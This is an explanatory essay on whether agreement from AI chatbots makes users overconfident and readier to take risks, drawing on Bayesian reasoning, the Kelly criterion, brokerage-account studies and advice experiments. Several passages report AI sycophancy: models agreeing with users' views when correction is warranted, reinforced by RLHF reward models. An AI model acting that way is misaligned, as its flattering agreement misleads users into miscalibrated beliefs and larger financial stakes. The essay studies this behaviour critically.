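# Does agreement from AI advisors make users overconfident and readier to take risks?

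## Confidence, accuracy and the weight an advisor's agreement deserves

Suppose someone is leaning towards buying shares in a small company. They think there is a 60% chance that the shares will beat an index fund over the next year. They describe the plan to an ordinary AI chatbot, which replies that the plan is sound. They become more confident and buy more shares than they had intended.

The exchange may have changed the person's confidence, meaning the probability they give to being right (or, where researchers use a rating scale, how sure they say they are). It may also have changed their accuracy, if people who consult the chatbot are right more often than people who do not. And it has changed their action, here the size of the purchase. These outcomes can change independently. If the chatbot would have objected to a bad plan, its approval is evidence that the plan is good, and the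 added confidence and some of the added money may be warranted. If it would have approved almost anything, the person has learned very little from its approval and has put more money at risk.

The chatbot's reply is an example of confirming feedback because it supports the judgement the user has already stated, whether or not that judgement is right. If we know how the advisor behaves, we can calculate exactly how much such a reply should change the user's confidence. Without that calculation, we cannot tell whether a user who feels surer after a chat has become overconfident or has sensibly learned something.

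### Being sure and being right

Overconfidence is confidence above what accuracy warrants. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, found that researchers had been using the word for three different errors. The first is overestimating one's own performance, as when a student thinks he got five questions right on a ten-question quiz but got three. The second is overplacement, or ranking oneself too high, as when a student believes she has the best score in the class but half the class did better. The third is overprecision, or being too sure of a belief. People asked for ranges that they are 90% sure contain figures such as the length of the Nile give ranges so narrow that fewer than half contain the true figure.

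People do not always make these errors together. They tend to overestimate their own scores on hard tasks but rank themselves below others, while on easy tasks they underestimate their scores and rank themselves too high. So a chatbot might make an investor too sure about one company without raising their opinion of their own investing skill, and an experiment that measured only self-ranking would miss the harm.

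A common way to measure confidence is to ask people a question with two possible answers, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and have them choose one and state the probability, from 50% to 100%, that they are correct. A single answer reveals little, since someone who was 70% sure and turned out wrong may have judged the evidence well. Researchers therefore use many answers to assess calibration, which is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. A person is well calibrated if about 70% of the answers they hold with 70% confidence are correct, and likewise at other levels.

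The simplest measure of the mismatch between confidence and accuracy is the overconfidence gap, which is mean confidence minus the share of answers that are correct. Someone who is 80% sure on average and right 60% of the time has a gap of 20 percentage points. Moore and Healy point out that with two-option questions the gap cannot separate overestimation from overprecision, because a person who is too sure they chose the right answer makes both errors at once.

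Someone who states 60% for every answer and is right 60% of the time has no gap between confidence and accuracy, but they also cannot tell their good answers from their bad ones. The Brier score accounts for this. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. A person who always states 50% scores 0.25. Someone who is right 60% of the time does worse than that if they always state 80%, scoring 0.28, and slightly better if they always state 60%, scoring 0.24. Such scores depend on people reporting what they really believe, and the way researchers ask for the number can affect what people report.

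Willingness to act is how readily a person commits money, effort or reputation to a judgement. It should be measured separately from confidence, and the best evidence for it is a real choice. A risky action is a choice that widens the spread of possible outcomes, such as a larger bet. It is a mistake only if the odds or the person's own preferences do not justify it. Risky choices can also have causes other than overconfidence. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* notes that young people seem to make riskier choices, but may simply tolerate more risk. The investor in the example might likewise have bought more shares because the conversation made the purchase feel less daunting, without changing their estimate of the chance of success.

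### Why a chatbot may agree too readily

Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to fit its answers to the user's stated view, by agreeing, flattering or selecting supporting arguments. Researchers differ on which agreement counts as sycophantic. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts only inappropriate agreement, where the context called for correction, qualification or resistance. The test suite SycEval, summarised in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025), also includes cases where the model goes along with a user who is right, which it labels "progressive", as opposed to "regressive" cases, where the user is wrong. Anyone judging what a chatbot's approval is worth needs to know whether it has the tendency, because a sycophantic model and a frank one may give identical replies to a good plan and differ only in their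 replies to bad ones.

Training is part of the explanation. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect human judgements about which of two replies is better, fit a "reward model" that predicts those judgements, and train the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. If the human raters tend to prefer replies that endorse what the user said, the reward model learns the same preference and the training can amplify it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out mathematically when this happens and then examined public reward models. They added a user's mistaken view or challenge to questions, generated 64 replies that went along with the error and 64 that corrected it, and compared the scores. For roughly 30–40% of the questions, the replies that went along with the error scored higher on average. Such a reward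 favours whatever the user already thinks, so two people with opposite leanings on the same question can each get agreement.

It is less clear how much human raters are to blame. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded the replies in three large collections of human preferences. Raters favored the more agreeable reply, but by margins of only 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Ties were the most common result, and the preference was often strongest where the user was right. These results weaken the claim that models learn to flatter because people reward flattery, though a model could still learn a broad habit of agreeing from cases where agreement was correct. The same team found a bigger effect when the models were in use. Placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points on average across 14 models. A chatbot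 with a stored description of its user may therefore judge that user's plans less well than the same model without one.

### What a "yes" is worth

If the owners of 100 plans like the investor's each think their plan is 60% likely to succeed, and they are well calibrated, then 60 of the plans are good and 40 are bad.

An advisor who judges plans independently of the owner and is right 80% of the time would approve 48 of the 60 good plans and 8 of the 40 bad ones. Of the 56 approved plans, 48 are good, or 86%. The advisor's agreement therefore justifies raising the owner's confidence that a plan is good from 60% to 86%.

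A sycophantic advisor might agree 95% of the time when the owner is right and 80% of the time when the owner is wrong. Out of 100 plans, 60 of them good, it would approve 57 good plans and 32 bad ones, so 64% of the plans it approved would be good. The owner hears the same answer as before, but it should raise their confidence in a plan by only four percentage points, from 60% to 64%.

The general rule behind the counting is Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

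posterior odds = prior odds × P(advisor agrees if user is right) / P(advisor agrees if user is wrong)

Confidence of 60% corresponds to odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. The independent advisor's agreement multiplies the odds by 0.80/0.20 = 4, which raises them to 6, or 86% confidence. The sycophantic advisor's agreement multiplies them by 0.95/0.80, about 1.19, which raises them to only 1.78, or 64%. An advisor's disagreement multiplies the odds by its chance of disagreeing when the user is right divided by its chance of disagreeing when the user is wrong.

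| Advisor | Agrees if user is right | Agrees if user is wrong | Chance user is right after agreement | Chance user is right after disagreement | Agreements per 100 plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, right 80% of the time | 80% | 20% | 86% | 27% | 56 |
| Sycophantic | 95% | 80% | 64% | 27% | 89 |

The value of an advisor's agreement depends on the ratio of how often it agrees with good plans to how often it agrees with bad ones. An advisor that agrees with most plans can still be informative if it withholds agreement from the bad ones. If it agrees equally often with good and bad plans, its agreement is useless, even if it agrees only half the time. Users therefore can't judge a chatbot's praise just by noticing that it has praised their good ideas, because they also need to know how often it praises bad ones.

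In the disagreement column, the chance that the user is right falls to 27% after an objection from either the sycophantic or the independent advisor. The sycophantic advisor objects to 5% of good plans and 20% of bad ones, so its objection quadruples the odds that a plan is bad. But it objects to only 11 plans in 100, against 44 for the independent advisor, so most people with bad plans get no warning from it.

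If the user mistakes the sycophantic advisor for the independent one, they will be 86% sure after hearing agreement when they should be 64% sure. If they also abandon the plans the advisor rejects, their final judgement is right on 65 of the 100 plans, up from 60 before they asked anyone. Their mean confidence, however, rises from 60% to 84%, and their Brier score worsens from 0.24 to 0.27. An experimenter who measured only accuracy would conclude that the chatbot had helped, and would miss that the user had become much worse calibrated.

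A sycophantic advisor therefore makes users overconfident only if they give its agreement more weight than it deserves. A user who knew the two agreement rates would move to 64% and be perfectly calibrated. Some users do discount flattery that they expect, but it is hard to know how far to discount it. Nobody shows users the 80% figure, and someone who has put a handful of plans to a chatbot over a year or two cannot estimate it from experience.

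The formula values only the agreement itself, but a chatbot usually gives reasons too. If it mentions that the company has just lost its largest customer, the user can check that fact, which deserves weight however readily the chatbot agrees with people. But even true reasons can mislead if an advisor gives only the ones that favour the plan. The formula also assumes that the user's starting confidence is justified. If that confidence is too high, every later estimate will be too high as well. For example, if the investor's 60% should have been 50%, the independent advisor's agreement justifies only 80% confidence, and the sycophantic advisor's only 54%.

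### From belief to stake

The harm from being 22 points overconfident depends on how the person acts on that confidence. Suppose the investor repeatedly faces an even-odds bet, in which they win or lose exactly the amount they stake, and they stake the same fraction of their wealth each time. They want their wealth to grow as fast as possible in the long run.

If they stake a fraction f, a win multiplies their wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Because the results multiply, it helps to work with the logarithm of wealth, which turns the multiplication into addition. With a chance p of winning, log wealth changes on average by

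g(f) = p log(1 + f) + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

per bet. Thorp (2006), in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*, gives the derivation. Setting the slope of g to zero yields the best stake, f = 2p − 1. Gamblers and investors know this as the Kelly criterion, after John Kelly of Bell Labs. At even chances the best stake is nothing, and at certainty it is everything.

Before consulting anyone, the investor would stake 20% of their wealth (2 × 0.60 − 1). If a sycophantic advisor agreed and the investor mistook it for an independent one, they would stake 71%. The true chance is 64%, so the right stake is 28%.

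A 28% stake increases log wealth by about 0.040 per bet, a typical gain of 4%, while a 71% stake reduces it by about 0.105, a typical loss of 10%. After ten bets, someone staking the right amount, 28%, would typically have about one and a half times their starting wealth, and the overconfident investor staking 71% would have about a third of theirs. The overconfident investor expects typical growth of about 33% a bet, which is what the 71% stake would bring if the chance of winning really were 86%. The bet is favourable, winning nearly two times in three, and the investor loses money only because the agreement led them to stake too much.

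The investor needed to be only 13 points too sure, rather than 22, for this to happen. With a true chance of 64%, long-run growth falls to zero at a stake of about 53%, the amount that someone 77% sure would choose. Thorp reports a theorem that for any stake above this break-even point, wealth tends towards zero with probability one as the bets continue. Ziemba, a finance scholar at the University of British Columbia, warns that growth-maximising strategies are very sensitive to errors in their inputs and can bankrupt investors whose estimates are wrong.

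Whether the larger stake is a mistake depends on what the investor wants. Someone who cared only about average wealth would willingly stake 71% or even more, since each bet at 71% adds about 20% to wealth on average. But that average comes from a few very lucky runs of bets, and nearly everyone else ends up poor. Haghani and Dewey (2017), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, note that the Kelly rule implies more tolerance of risk than most people show, so an ordinary saver might want to stake less than 28%. Buying real shares is also less risky than this bet, because shares that do badly seldom lose all their value within a year.

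Haghani and Dewey's experiment shows that people can bet badly even when they know the odds. They gave 61 people, mostly students of economics and finance and young finance professionals, $25 each and half an hour to bet on a simulated coin. They told everyone that the coin had a 60% chance of landing heads, which matches the investor's starting confidence. The Kelly stake was 20% of the balance on heads each time, and in the researchers' simulations a steady stake of 10–20% took about 95% of players to the $250 maximum. Only 21% of the real players reached it, and 28% went bust. Eighteen staked everything on a single flip, and 41 bet on tails at some point. Most of those who answered a question about the odds afterwards said they had believed them. So we can't assume that people who become more confident will stake more, or that greater confidence caused any larger stakes an experiment finds.

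### When agreement is good evidence

It can still be reasonable to gain confidence from agreement. When people form their views separately, agreement indicates accuracy, because there is one right answer and many possible wrong ones. Jaquiery and Yeung explain in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* that the truth two judges share pulls their answers together, while errors they do not share push the answers apart.

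For a question with two possible answers, suppose the user is right with probability a and the advisor, independently, with probability b. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so they agree with probability

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

The rate of agreement rises with the advisor's accuracy, b, as long as the user does better than chance. Our investor, who is right 60% of the time, would agree with an 80%-accurate advisor on 56% of questions and with a 60%-accurate advisor on 52%, a difference so small that it takes many questions to notice. With more than two possible answers, agreement is stronger evidence that the user is right, because a user and an advisor who are both wrong will often choose different wrong answers. If there were five options and the advisor's errors fell evenly on the wrong ones, agreement from an 80%-accurate advisor would raise the investor's chance of being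 right from 60% to 96%.

*How wise is the crowd* (Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier, 2025) used simulations to test whether agreement signals accuracy when informants vary in competence but judge independently and share no bias. Answers that converged tended to be more accurate across all the group sizes and mixtures of competence tested. In six experiments with 1,197 people in the UK, participants also took agreement as a sign of accuracy, even when they knew nothing about the informants, though they did so less strongly when the informants shared a systematic bias. Trusting agreement is a reasonable habit that most people have had good reason to learn.

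How much weight an advisor's agreement deserves depends on the advisor's independence, and a chatbot that hears the user's plan before judging it is unlikely to be independent. A user could ask about the company without revealing which way they lean. That would remove the most direct way their view can shape the answer, but it wouldn't remove any mistakes that the user and chatbot have both picked up from the same newspapers and websites.

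Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, deliberately built advisors that break the independence condition. Participants saw two boxes of dots for a fraction of a second, judged which held more, and said how sure they were. They then heard an advisor's recorded opinion and answered again. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that first answers were right about 70% of the time.

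In the second of their experiments, with 46 people, two of the advisors each agreed about 5.5 times in 7 when the participant was right. When the participant was wrong, the accurate advisor agreed 0.5 times in 3 and the inaccurate one 2.5 times in 3. By the odds formula, a participant who is 70% sure should become 92% sure if the accurate advisor agrees, but 69% sure if the inaccurate one does. The slight drop occurs because the inaccurate advisor is slightly more likely to agree with an error than with a correct answer. For the same reason, its disagreement should raise the participant's confidence to 75%.

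Half of the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong. The other half got no such feedback, and they reported more trust in advisors that had agreed with them more often. How often an advisor had been right had no detectable effect on these ratings. Accurate advisors did shift these participants' confidence in their answers somewhat more, but agreement had a larger effect. Participants who got feedback clearly favoured accurate advisors, but they also trusted an advisor somewhat more if it had often agreed with them.

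Pescetelli and Yeung think people use their own certainty as a substitute for feedback when they have none. If an advisor agrees with an answer they are sure of, they infer that the advisor is probably accurate. This method works when the advisor's errors are independent of their own, and the researchers designed a third experiment to show where it fails. They gave three advisors the same accuracy and the same overall rate of agreement, but had one agree most often when the participant was correct and confident. Participants who received no feedback gave that advisor the highest trust ratings, though its lead was statistically clear over only one of the other two. Participants who received feedback gave it the lowest ratings.

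Judging dots is very different from choosing shares, and these advisors were recorded human voices rather than AI models. Investors seem worse off in one respect, because someone judging dots can learn within seconds that they were wrong, whereas an investor waits a year and then has to separate a bad judgement from bad luck. Investors are therefore much more like the group without feedback.

People may also seek out agreement that misleads them. Across nine experiments with 360 participants, Jaquiery and Yeung let people get to know two advisors and then choose which to consult. When one advisor agreed more often than the other and participants received no feedback, they picked the more agreeable one 61% of the time when judging dots and 63% of the time when dating historical events. With feedback on the dates, the figure was 52%, though the data were too noisy to establish that feedback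 had made the difference. Another experiment included one advisor who agreed with 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, and another who agreed 80% of the time whether the participant was right or wrong. By the odds formula, the second advisor's agreement provides no evidence that an answer is right, because the ratio is one. Participants' accuracy rose by about five percentage points with the first advisor and fell by about one point with the second. When they could choose between the two without feedback, their preferences varied widely, with some favouring accuracy and others agreement.

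In an older experiment, reported in *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision*, Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2009) asked people to estimate the calories in measured portions of food, showed them three advisors' estimates, and let them revise their own. On half the trials, the three estimates were drawn at random from a pool of 100. On the other half, they were the ones closest to the participant's first estimate, which is roughly what a sycophantic advisor provides. People were more confident but less accurate after seeing the selected estimates. They also bet on their own accuracy more often, 58% of the time after selected estimates and 42% after random ones, according to extracts from the paper in *Echo Chamber Confidence*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. On every trial, a heading on the screen showed which kind of estimates they were getting, and Yaniv and colleagues (2008)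 remark in a conference summary that people were more confident in their less accurate estimates despite knowing how the opinions had been sampled.

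## Investors' accounts and message boards before AI advice

To find out whether overconfidence costs people money, researchers have mostly studied the brokerage accounts of ordinary investors. Brokers record the date, price and commission of every trade, and researchers can use later share prices to judge how each decision turned out. Heavy trading can also suggest overconfidence. If one investor sells a stock to another and both are trying to beat the market, one of them is making a mistake, and overconfidence would explain why both were willing to trade. Daniel and Hirshleifer (2016), in *Overconfident Investors, Predictable Returns, and Excessive Trading*, argue that overconfidence can explain why individuals and professional managers trade aggressively even when this brings high risk and low returns after costs.

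None of these investors had an AI advisor, and their account records don't show who agreed with their plans. The records can help show whether overconfident people make trades that cost them money. Evidence on whether agreement makes investors more confident comes from online message boards, where investors can usually find strangers who share their opinion of a stock.

### What the heaviest traders lost

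Odean (1999), in *Do Investors Trade Too Much?*, followed 10,000 randomly chosen accounts at a US discount broker from 1987 to 1993. These customers had no broker recommending stocks to them, so nobody was urging them to trade for the sake of commissions. Selling one stock and buying another cost them about 5.9% on average, counting commissions and the gap between buying and selling prices. (Small trades raise this average. When Odean weighted trades by value, commissions took less than 1% each way.)

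An investor who switches stocks to make money should expect the new one to beat the old one by at least the cost of switching. If investors traded on worthless information, the stocks they bought would do about as well as the ones they sold, and they would lose only the trading costs. The customers in Odean's sample lost more than that, because the stocks they bought did worse than the ones they sold.

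| Time after the trade | Average return on stocks bought | Average return on stocks sold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four months | 1.8% | 3.2% | −1.4 points |
| One year | 5.7% | 9.0% | −3.3 points |
| Two years | 24.0% | 27.3% | −3.3 points |

Odean tested whether bad luck could explain the shortfall. He replaced each stock with a random one of similar size and similar accounting value relative to its price, kept the trading dates, and repeated this 1,000 times. The random stocks almost never produced as large a shortfall.

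People also sell shares because they need cash, want to reduce their tax bill or want less risk. To exclude these trades, Odean looked separately at investors who sold an entire holding at a profit and, within three weeks, bought stock in a company of similar or smaller size. Investors who needed the cash were unlikely to reinvest it so soon. Over the next year, the stocks they bought trailed the stocks they sold by 5.8 percentage points, a wider gap than when all trades were included.

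Overconfidence alone does not explain losses of this kind. In the theories Odean was testing, investors overrate the precision of their information, which Moore and Healy call overprecision. Such investors would trade too often, but they would not systematically pick the worse stock. Odean concludes that the investors he studied had useful information and misread it. Many may have bought stocks that caught their attention through unusual gains or losses, and some may have bought just before a rise ended, though Odean did not test these explanations. The losses therefore reflect inaccurate judgements as well as whatever confidence made people willing to pay 5.9% to act on them.

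Barber and Odean (2000), in *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth*, studied 66,465 households with accounts at a large discount broker from 1991 to 1996. The households that traded most earned 11.4% a year, while the average household earned 16.4% and the market returned 17.9%. Over six years at those rates, $10,000 would grow to about $19,100 for the most active households, $24,900 for the average household and $26,900 in the market.

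Trading costs account for most of the shortfall in returns. As Dorn and Sengmueller (2007) note in *Trading as Entertainment*, the most active fifth of these households did about as well as the least active fifth before costs, and about six percentage points a year worse after them. But anyone who trades heavily without picking better stocks will fall behind after costs, whether they trade out of overconfidence, for enjoyment or because they keep needing cash. Barber and Odean write that overconfidence can explain the heavy trading and the poor results, but the account data included no measure of investors' confidence.

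### Men, women and overconfidence

Barber and Odean (2001), in *Boys will be Boys*, tried to avoid this problem by comparing men with women. Psychologists had found that men are more overconfident than women in areas such as finance. If overconfidence drives trading, men should therefore trade more and lose more as a result. In data from over 35,000 households, men traded 45% more than women. Trading reduced men's net returns by 2.65 percentage points a year and women's by 1.72.

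The difference was larger among single people. Single men traded 67% more than single women, according to UC Davis' *Overconfidence Defrauds Investors, Study Finds*, a university summary of the working paper. This fits the overconfidence theory, since a married account holder may be acting partly on a spouse's views, but it fits almost any other difference between men and women equally well, such as men enjoying trading more or minding risk less. In a sample of about a third of the accounts, 62.5% of men and 47.8% of women described their investment experience as good or extensive, but we can't tell whether the men were exaggerating without knowing how much experience they had. The comparison confirmed a prediction of the theory, but it used gender as a poor substitute for asking people how confident they were.

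### Trading for fun

Dorn and Sengmueller surveyed more than 1,000 clients of a large German discount broker, asking among other things whether they enjoyed investing and gambling, and combined the answers with the clients' trading records. They called trading excess if savings, cash needs or rebalancing couldn't explain it. If a client sold a complete holding and bought something else within three weeks, they counted both the sale and the purchase as excess. The average client turned over 15% of their portfolio each month, and about two-thirds of that was excess.

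Clients who strongly agreed that "games are only fun when money is involved" turned over 24% of their portfolios a month, twice the rate of those who strongly disagreed. Almost all of the difference was in excess trading. Clients who enjoyed investing or risky propositions also traded more, after the researchers allowed for age, gender, education, income and wealth. Dorn and Sengmueller cite a Finnish study by Grinblatt and Keloharju that used speeding tickets as a sign of thrill-seeking and found that investors with more tickets tended to trade more.

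If people trade for fun, they may not be making a mistake. They pay commissions for a hobby, much as lottery players pay for tickets that lose money on average. However, the survey was done after the trading, and only about 6% of the clients the broker invited took part. Enjoyment may also come partly from confidence, since people tend to enjoy what they think they are good at.

The survey also covered three aspects of overconfidence. Clients who said they were much better informed than the average investor traded more. Neither crediting past successes to their own skill nor feeling in control of their plans and finances predicted trading. Enjoyment still predicted trading in an analysis that included all three.

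Earlier direct tests, which Dorn and Sengmueller summarise, had also found little link between overconfidence and trading. Glaser and Weber compared nine measures of overconfidence with the trading of 200 German brokerage customers, and none of the measures helped explain who traded most. When they left out the most aggressive traders, customers who thought themselves better-than-average investors did trade more. In a trading experiment with students, Deaves, Lüders and Luo found that only one of three measures reliably predicted trading. Another experiment, by Biais and colleagues, found little or no relation.

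In these surveys, therefore, the belief that most clearly predicts trading is that one is a better investor than others. When mistaken, this belief is overplacement, whereas the theories of excessive trading assume overprecision. The surveys provide little evidence on whether investors trade more when a chatbot, or anyone else, makes them more certain about a single company.

Many investors are better informed than average, so claiming to be is not always an error either. For *Disposed to Be Overconfident*, Gödker, Odean and Smeets (2026) asked clients of a Dutch financial institution to estimate how many of its other retail investors had earned a higher return than they had in 2019, then compared the answers with the actual returns. Investors who ranked themselves higher had traded more between 2013 and 2020, even after the researchers controlled for their actual rank. But the 1,479 investors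 were hardly overconfident as a group. On average, they thought they had beaten 55.7% of the other clients, and they had actually beaten 54.7%.

Trading a lot is also different from taking large risks. Someone who switches between two cautious funds every week will lose money to costs without much widening the range of possible outcomes. In the German data, clients who strongly agreed that they enjoyed risky propositions held stocks and funds with an average volatility of 52% a year, compared with 39% for those who strongly disagreed. They also spread their money over fewer holdings. These riskier portfolios may have suited the people who chose them.

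### Counting wins

Odean suggests that investors keep trading without noticing how much it costs them because few look up how a stock did after they sold it, and because the market rose so much between 1987 and 1993 that most were probably happy with their results anyway. Investors also tend to sell stocks that have gained and keep those that have lost, a habit known as the disposition effect. Gödker and colleagues propose that this habit adds to overconfidence. In their account, investors judge their own skill by counting the sales on which they made or lost money. Someone who sells the winners and keeps the losers will build a good record of sales even if the portfolio as a whole is doing badly.

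The Dutch data fit this account. After controlling for true rank, investors ranked themselves 0.36 percentile points higher for each additional sale at a gain, net of sales at a loss. But people who like to think well of themselves might both avoid selling at a loss and rank themselves highly, so the researchers ran experiments in which a computer decided what to sell.

In the first, 301 people in the United States picked imaginary stocks. A quarter of the stocks had a 60% chance of rising in each period, and the rest had a 40% chance. Participants could see each stock's last three price changes but not its chance of rising. They held five stocks at a time, and after each of the first four periods the computer sold one and they chose a replacement. For some participants, assigned at random, the computer sold a stock that had gained whenever there was one, and for the others it sold a stock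 that had lost. Everyone could also see the gains and losses on the stocks they still held.

Over two rounds, participants in the group that sold winners made a gain on an average of 7.7 of their 8 sales, compared with 1.0 in the group that sold losers. Both groups picked about 5.8 good stocks out of 18 on average, and their portfolios ended up worth almost the same. Yet participants who had sold winners gave themselves a 59% chance of finishing in the top half of a group of ten if they played again, compared with 47% for those who had sold losers. Both groups overestimated how many good stocks they had picked, but the estimate was higher among those who had sold winners (7.8 against 6.9).

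In a later experiment, the researchers told 305 new participants how the computer chose which stocks to sell, and the gap remained, at 61% against 43%. But part of the gap reflects lost confidence. Across all the experiments, people who mainly saw losses gave themselves only a 45% chance of reaching the top half, which is too low for a group of average ability.

Gödker and colleagues also tested whether the forced sales changed how much people invested. After the sales, 602 participants received a new in-game balance of $180 and could buy up to six stocks at $30 each, leaving the rest in a safe bond. Those who had sold winners bought 3.6 stocks on average, and those who had sold losers bought 3.1. Three was the best number for someone who picked well and cared only about average winnings, because each further pick was less likely to be a good stock. About 55% of the winners' group bought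 more than three, compared with 42% of the losers' group. This 13-point gap shrinks to about 9 points after allowing for gender, performance and how many stocks people had bought before the sales began.

The extra risk cost participants little. A fourth stock lowered the expected final balance from $211.15 to $210.75, and the researchers paid out only a hundredth of the balance in real money. People might be more careful with their savings.

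Because the researchers assigned the sales at random, we know that the sales changed both confidence and investment, but not whether the change in confidence caused the change in investment. After a run of gains, people may feel freer to gamble regardless of how they rate their own skill. Gödker and colleagues cite Imas, who found that people avoid risk after selling at a loss but take more of it when they have lost the same amount and not yet sold.

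The experiment is much like consulting a sycophantic advisor. Participants in the winners' group got good news after almost every sale, however well they had chosen, and treated it as evidence of skill. They could also see the gains and losses on the stocks they still held, which were better evidence, but they gave these too little weight. However, the gains from their sales were real, and people might give less weight to a chatbot's opinion.

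### Agreement from other investors

Chen, Gu and Konana studied 72,019 interactions on 29 Yahoo! Finance message boards and found that users sought out and interacted with people who shared their opinions, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Financial Message Boards Birds of the Same Feather Flock Together* (2008). The finding is a correlation, so users may have chosen like-minded people to talk to, or they may have grown more alike by talking.

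Park, Konana and colleagues (2013), in *Information Valuation and Confirmation Bias in Virtual Communities*, studied how 502 investors on one of South Korea's largest message boards judged the messages they read. CXO Advisory, an investment site, summarises the 2010 working paper in *Seeking Confirming Opinions Rather Than Information?* and describes how the researchers measured confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Participants first rated a stock as a strong sell, a sell, a buy or a strong buy. They then read messages about the stock and said which opinion seemed to have the widest support, which had the strongest backing from news, and which came with the most convincing argument. People in all four categories tended to choose the opinion they already held, although the margin was small among those who had said "sell".

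Some of this might be reasonable. An investor who has studied a company and has good reasons to like it should find a favourable argument more convincing than an unfavourable one. The answers about which opinion had the widest support are harder to defend, because the number of people who hold a view does not depend on whether the view is right.

Park and colleagues found that investors who showed the bias were more overconfident, traded more actively and expected higher returns than the facts warranted. The bias was stronger among people who thought they knew a lot about the market and those with strong feelings about the stock. The working paper linked a stronger bias to worse investment performance after the survey, but the published version concludes only that taking part in such communities may not lead to better returns.

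The study does not establish CXO Advisory's conclusion that message boards make the typical investor trade more and earn less. It recruited its participants through a message board, so it had no comparison group of investors who didn't use one. Someone who was already overconfident might dismiss opposing messages and trade heavily without any encouragement from strangers. The study also relied on participants' own reports of how often they traded, and overconfident people may not report this accurately.

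Investors may want agreement most when they are least certain and a frank second opinion would be most useful. Kiplinger's *How to Cope With Your Confirmation Bias* reports that the researchers found more confirmation bias when stock prices were more volatile. Bin Gu, one of Park's co-authors, told the magazine that investors huddle with like-minded people at such times because "it makes them feel better".

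The agreement investors find on a message board is poor evidence about prices. According to *Echo Chambers in Investment Discussion Boards*, the optimism of posts had almost no correlation with later stock market returns, but it correlated with trading volume and volatility. A small number of leading members produced most of the opinion about the market, and many others resisted negative views. A reader who counted the optimistic posts would therefore overestimate how many people had reached that view independently. In trading simulations, 50–70% of users did worse than the market average, though the lower end of that range is no worse than expected from picking stocks at random. The link with trading volume could arise because news both excites posters and makes people trade.

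### Strangers on a board and a private chatbot

People who post on a message board usually don't know what a particular reader thinks. Readers introduce the bias when they choose which posts to read and believe. They can, in principle, correct for it by reading the opposing posts, which are often on the same page. A chatbot's reply, however, may already favour the user's view, and the user would have to ask for the opposing case.

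Strangers on a board also have their own motives. Someone who praises a stock may own it and profit if others buy. Park, Konana and colleagues (2010), in *An Investigation of Information Sharing and Seeking Behaviors in Virtual Communities*, surveyed 502 investors on a South Korean board and found that those who felt they belonged there, or found it entertaining, were more inclined to seek and share information on it. Those who wanted a good reputation were also more inclined to post. A chatbot has no shares to sell and no reputation to build among investors, so a user may trust its approval more than a stranger's. But one chatbot's approval may be less reassuring than that of a crowd of investors who have put their own money into the same stock.

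In the same survey, investors who thought they knew a lot about investing were less inclined to look for information on the board. If the same is true of chatbots, the most confident investors may be the least likely to consult one. But a chatbot takes less effort to use than a board, and users can ask it about a plan without risking public ridicule from strangers.

Boards and chatbots could also affect a market differently. A board that favours a stock mostly encourages people to buy it, while a sycophantic chatbot could encourage one user to buy a stock and another to sell it, and the two might trade with each other.

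## Experiments on questions with a correct answer

When questions have a correct answer, researchers can immediately compare people's confidence with their accuracy. They can also control the AI's answers, which helps show whether people become more confident because the AI agreed with them or simply because they now have an answer from a source they trust.

### Before and after the AI's answer

Researchers can tell these explanations apart only if they record what people think before they consult the AI. Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference?*, asked 81 people, most of them under 35, to read short descriptions of a patient's symptoms, choose one of three diagnoses and rate their confidence from 1 to 7. Participants then heard a voice give an AI's recommendation, with reasons, and again chose a diagnosis and rated their confidence. The researchers scripted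 the recommendations to confirm the person's initial diagnosis in four of their eight cases, chosen at random, and to contradict it in the other four.

Average confidence rose from 4.46 to 5.42 when the AI agreed with the answer the person had already given. When the AI disagreed, confidence hardly changed, going from 4.42 to 4.34, so hearing an AI's answer did not by itself raise confidence.

The average after disagreement combines opposite reactions. In 46% of these cases, participants switched to another diagnosis and were slightly surer of it than they had been of the old one (up 0.24 points). When they kept their diagnosis, they became less sure of it (down 0.36 points).

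Röthlingshöfer and colleagues interpret the lopsided result as confirmation bias. They argue that someone who gave equal weight to both kinds of advice would lose about as much confidence after disagreement as they gained after agreement. But that isn't true of someone who can switch to the AI's answer, because disagreement can also leave them more confident in their final choice. Suppose a person thinks one diagnosis is 50% likely and the other two 25% each, and the AI is right 70% of the time, with its errors split evenly between the wrong options. If the AI agrees, a perfectly rational person would become 82% sure. If it picks another diagnosis, they would switch to that one and be 61% sure, which is still more than the 50% they started with.

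The people who kept their diagnosis after the AI disagreed are better evidence of bias. Someone who starts out 85% sure should rise to 96% if the AI agrees and fall to 67% if the same AI disagrees, so disagreement should change their confidence more than agreement does. In the experiment, the confidence of people who kept their diagnosis after disagreement changed much less than that of people whose diagnosis the AI had confirmed. They may have thought the AI was unreliable, but then its agreement should not have raised confidence much either.

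The AI voice was as likely to confirm a wrong diagnosis as a right one, so by the odds formula its agreement was no evidence that a diagnosis was right. Participants had no way of knowing this. We also can't tell how overconfident they became, because the researchers, who are not doctors, did not judge whether the diagnoses were correct. Nobody answered twice without hearing the AI, so some of the change may have come from thinking about the case again.

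Half of the recommendations came in a warm, human-like voice with breaths and hesitations, and half in a flat, mechanical one. Participants found the human-like voice more trustworthy, but the type of voice had no detectable effect on how much agreement raised their confidence.

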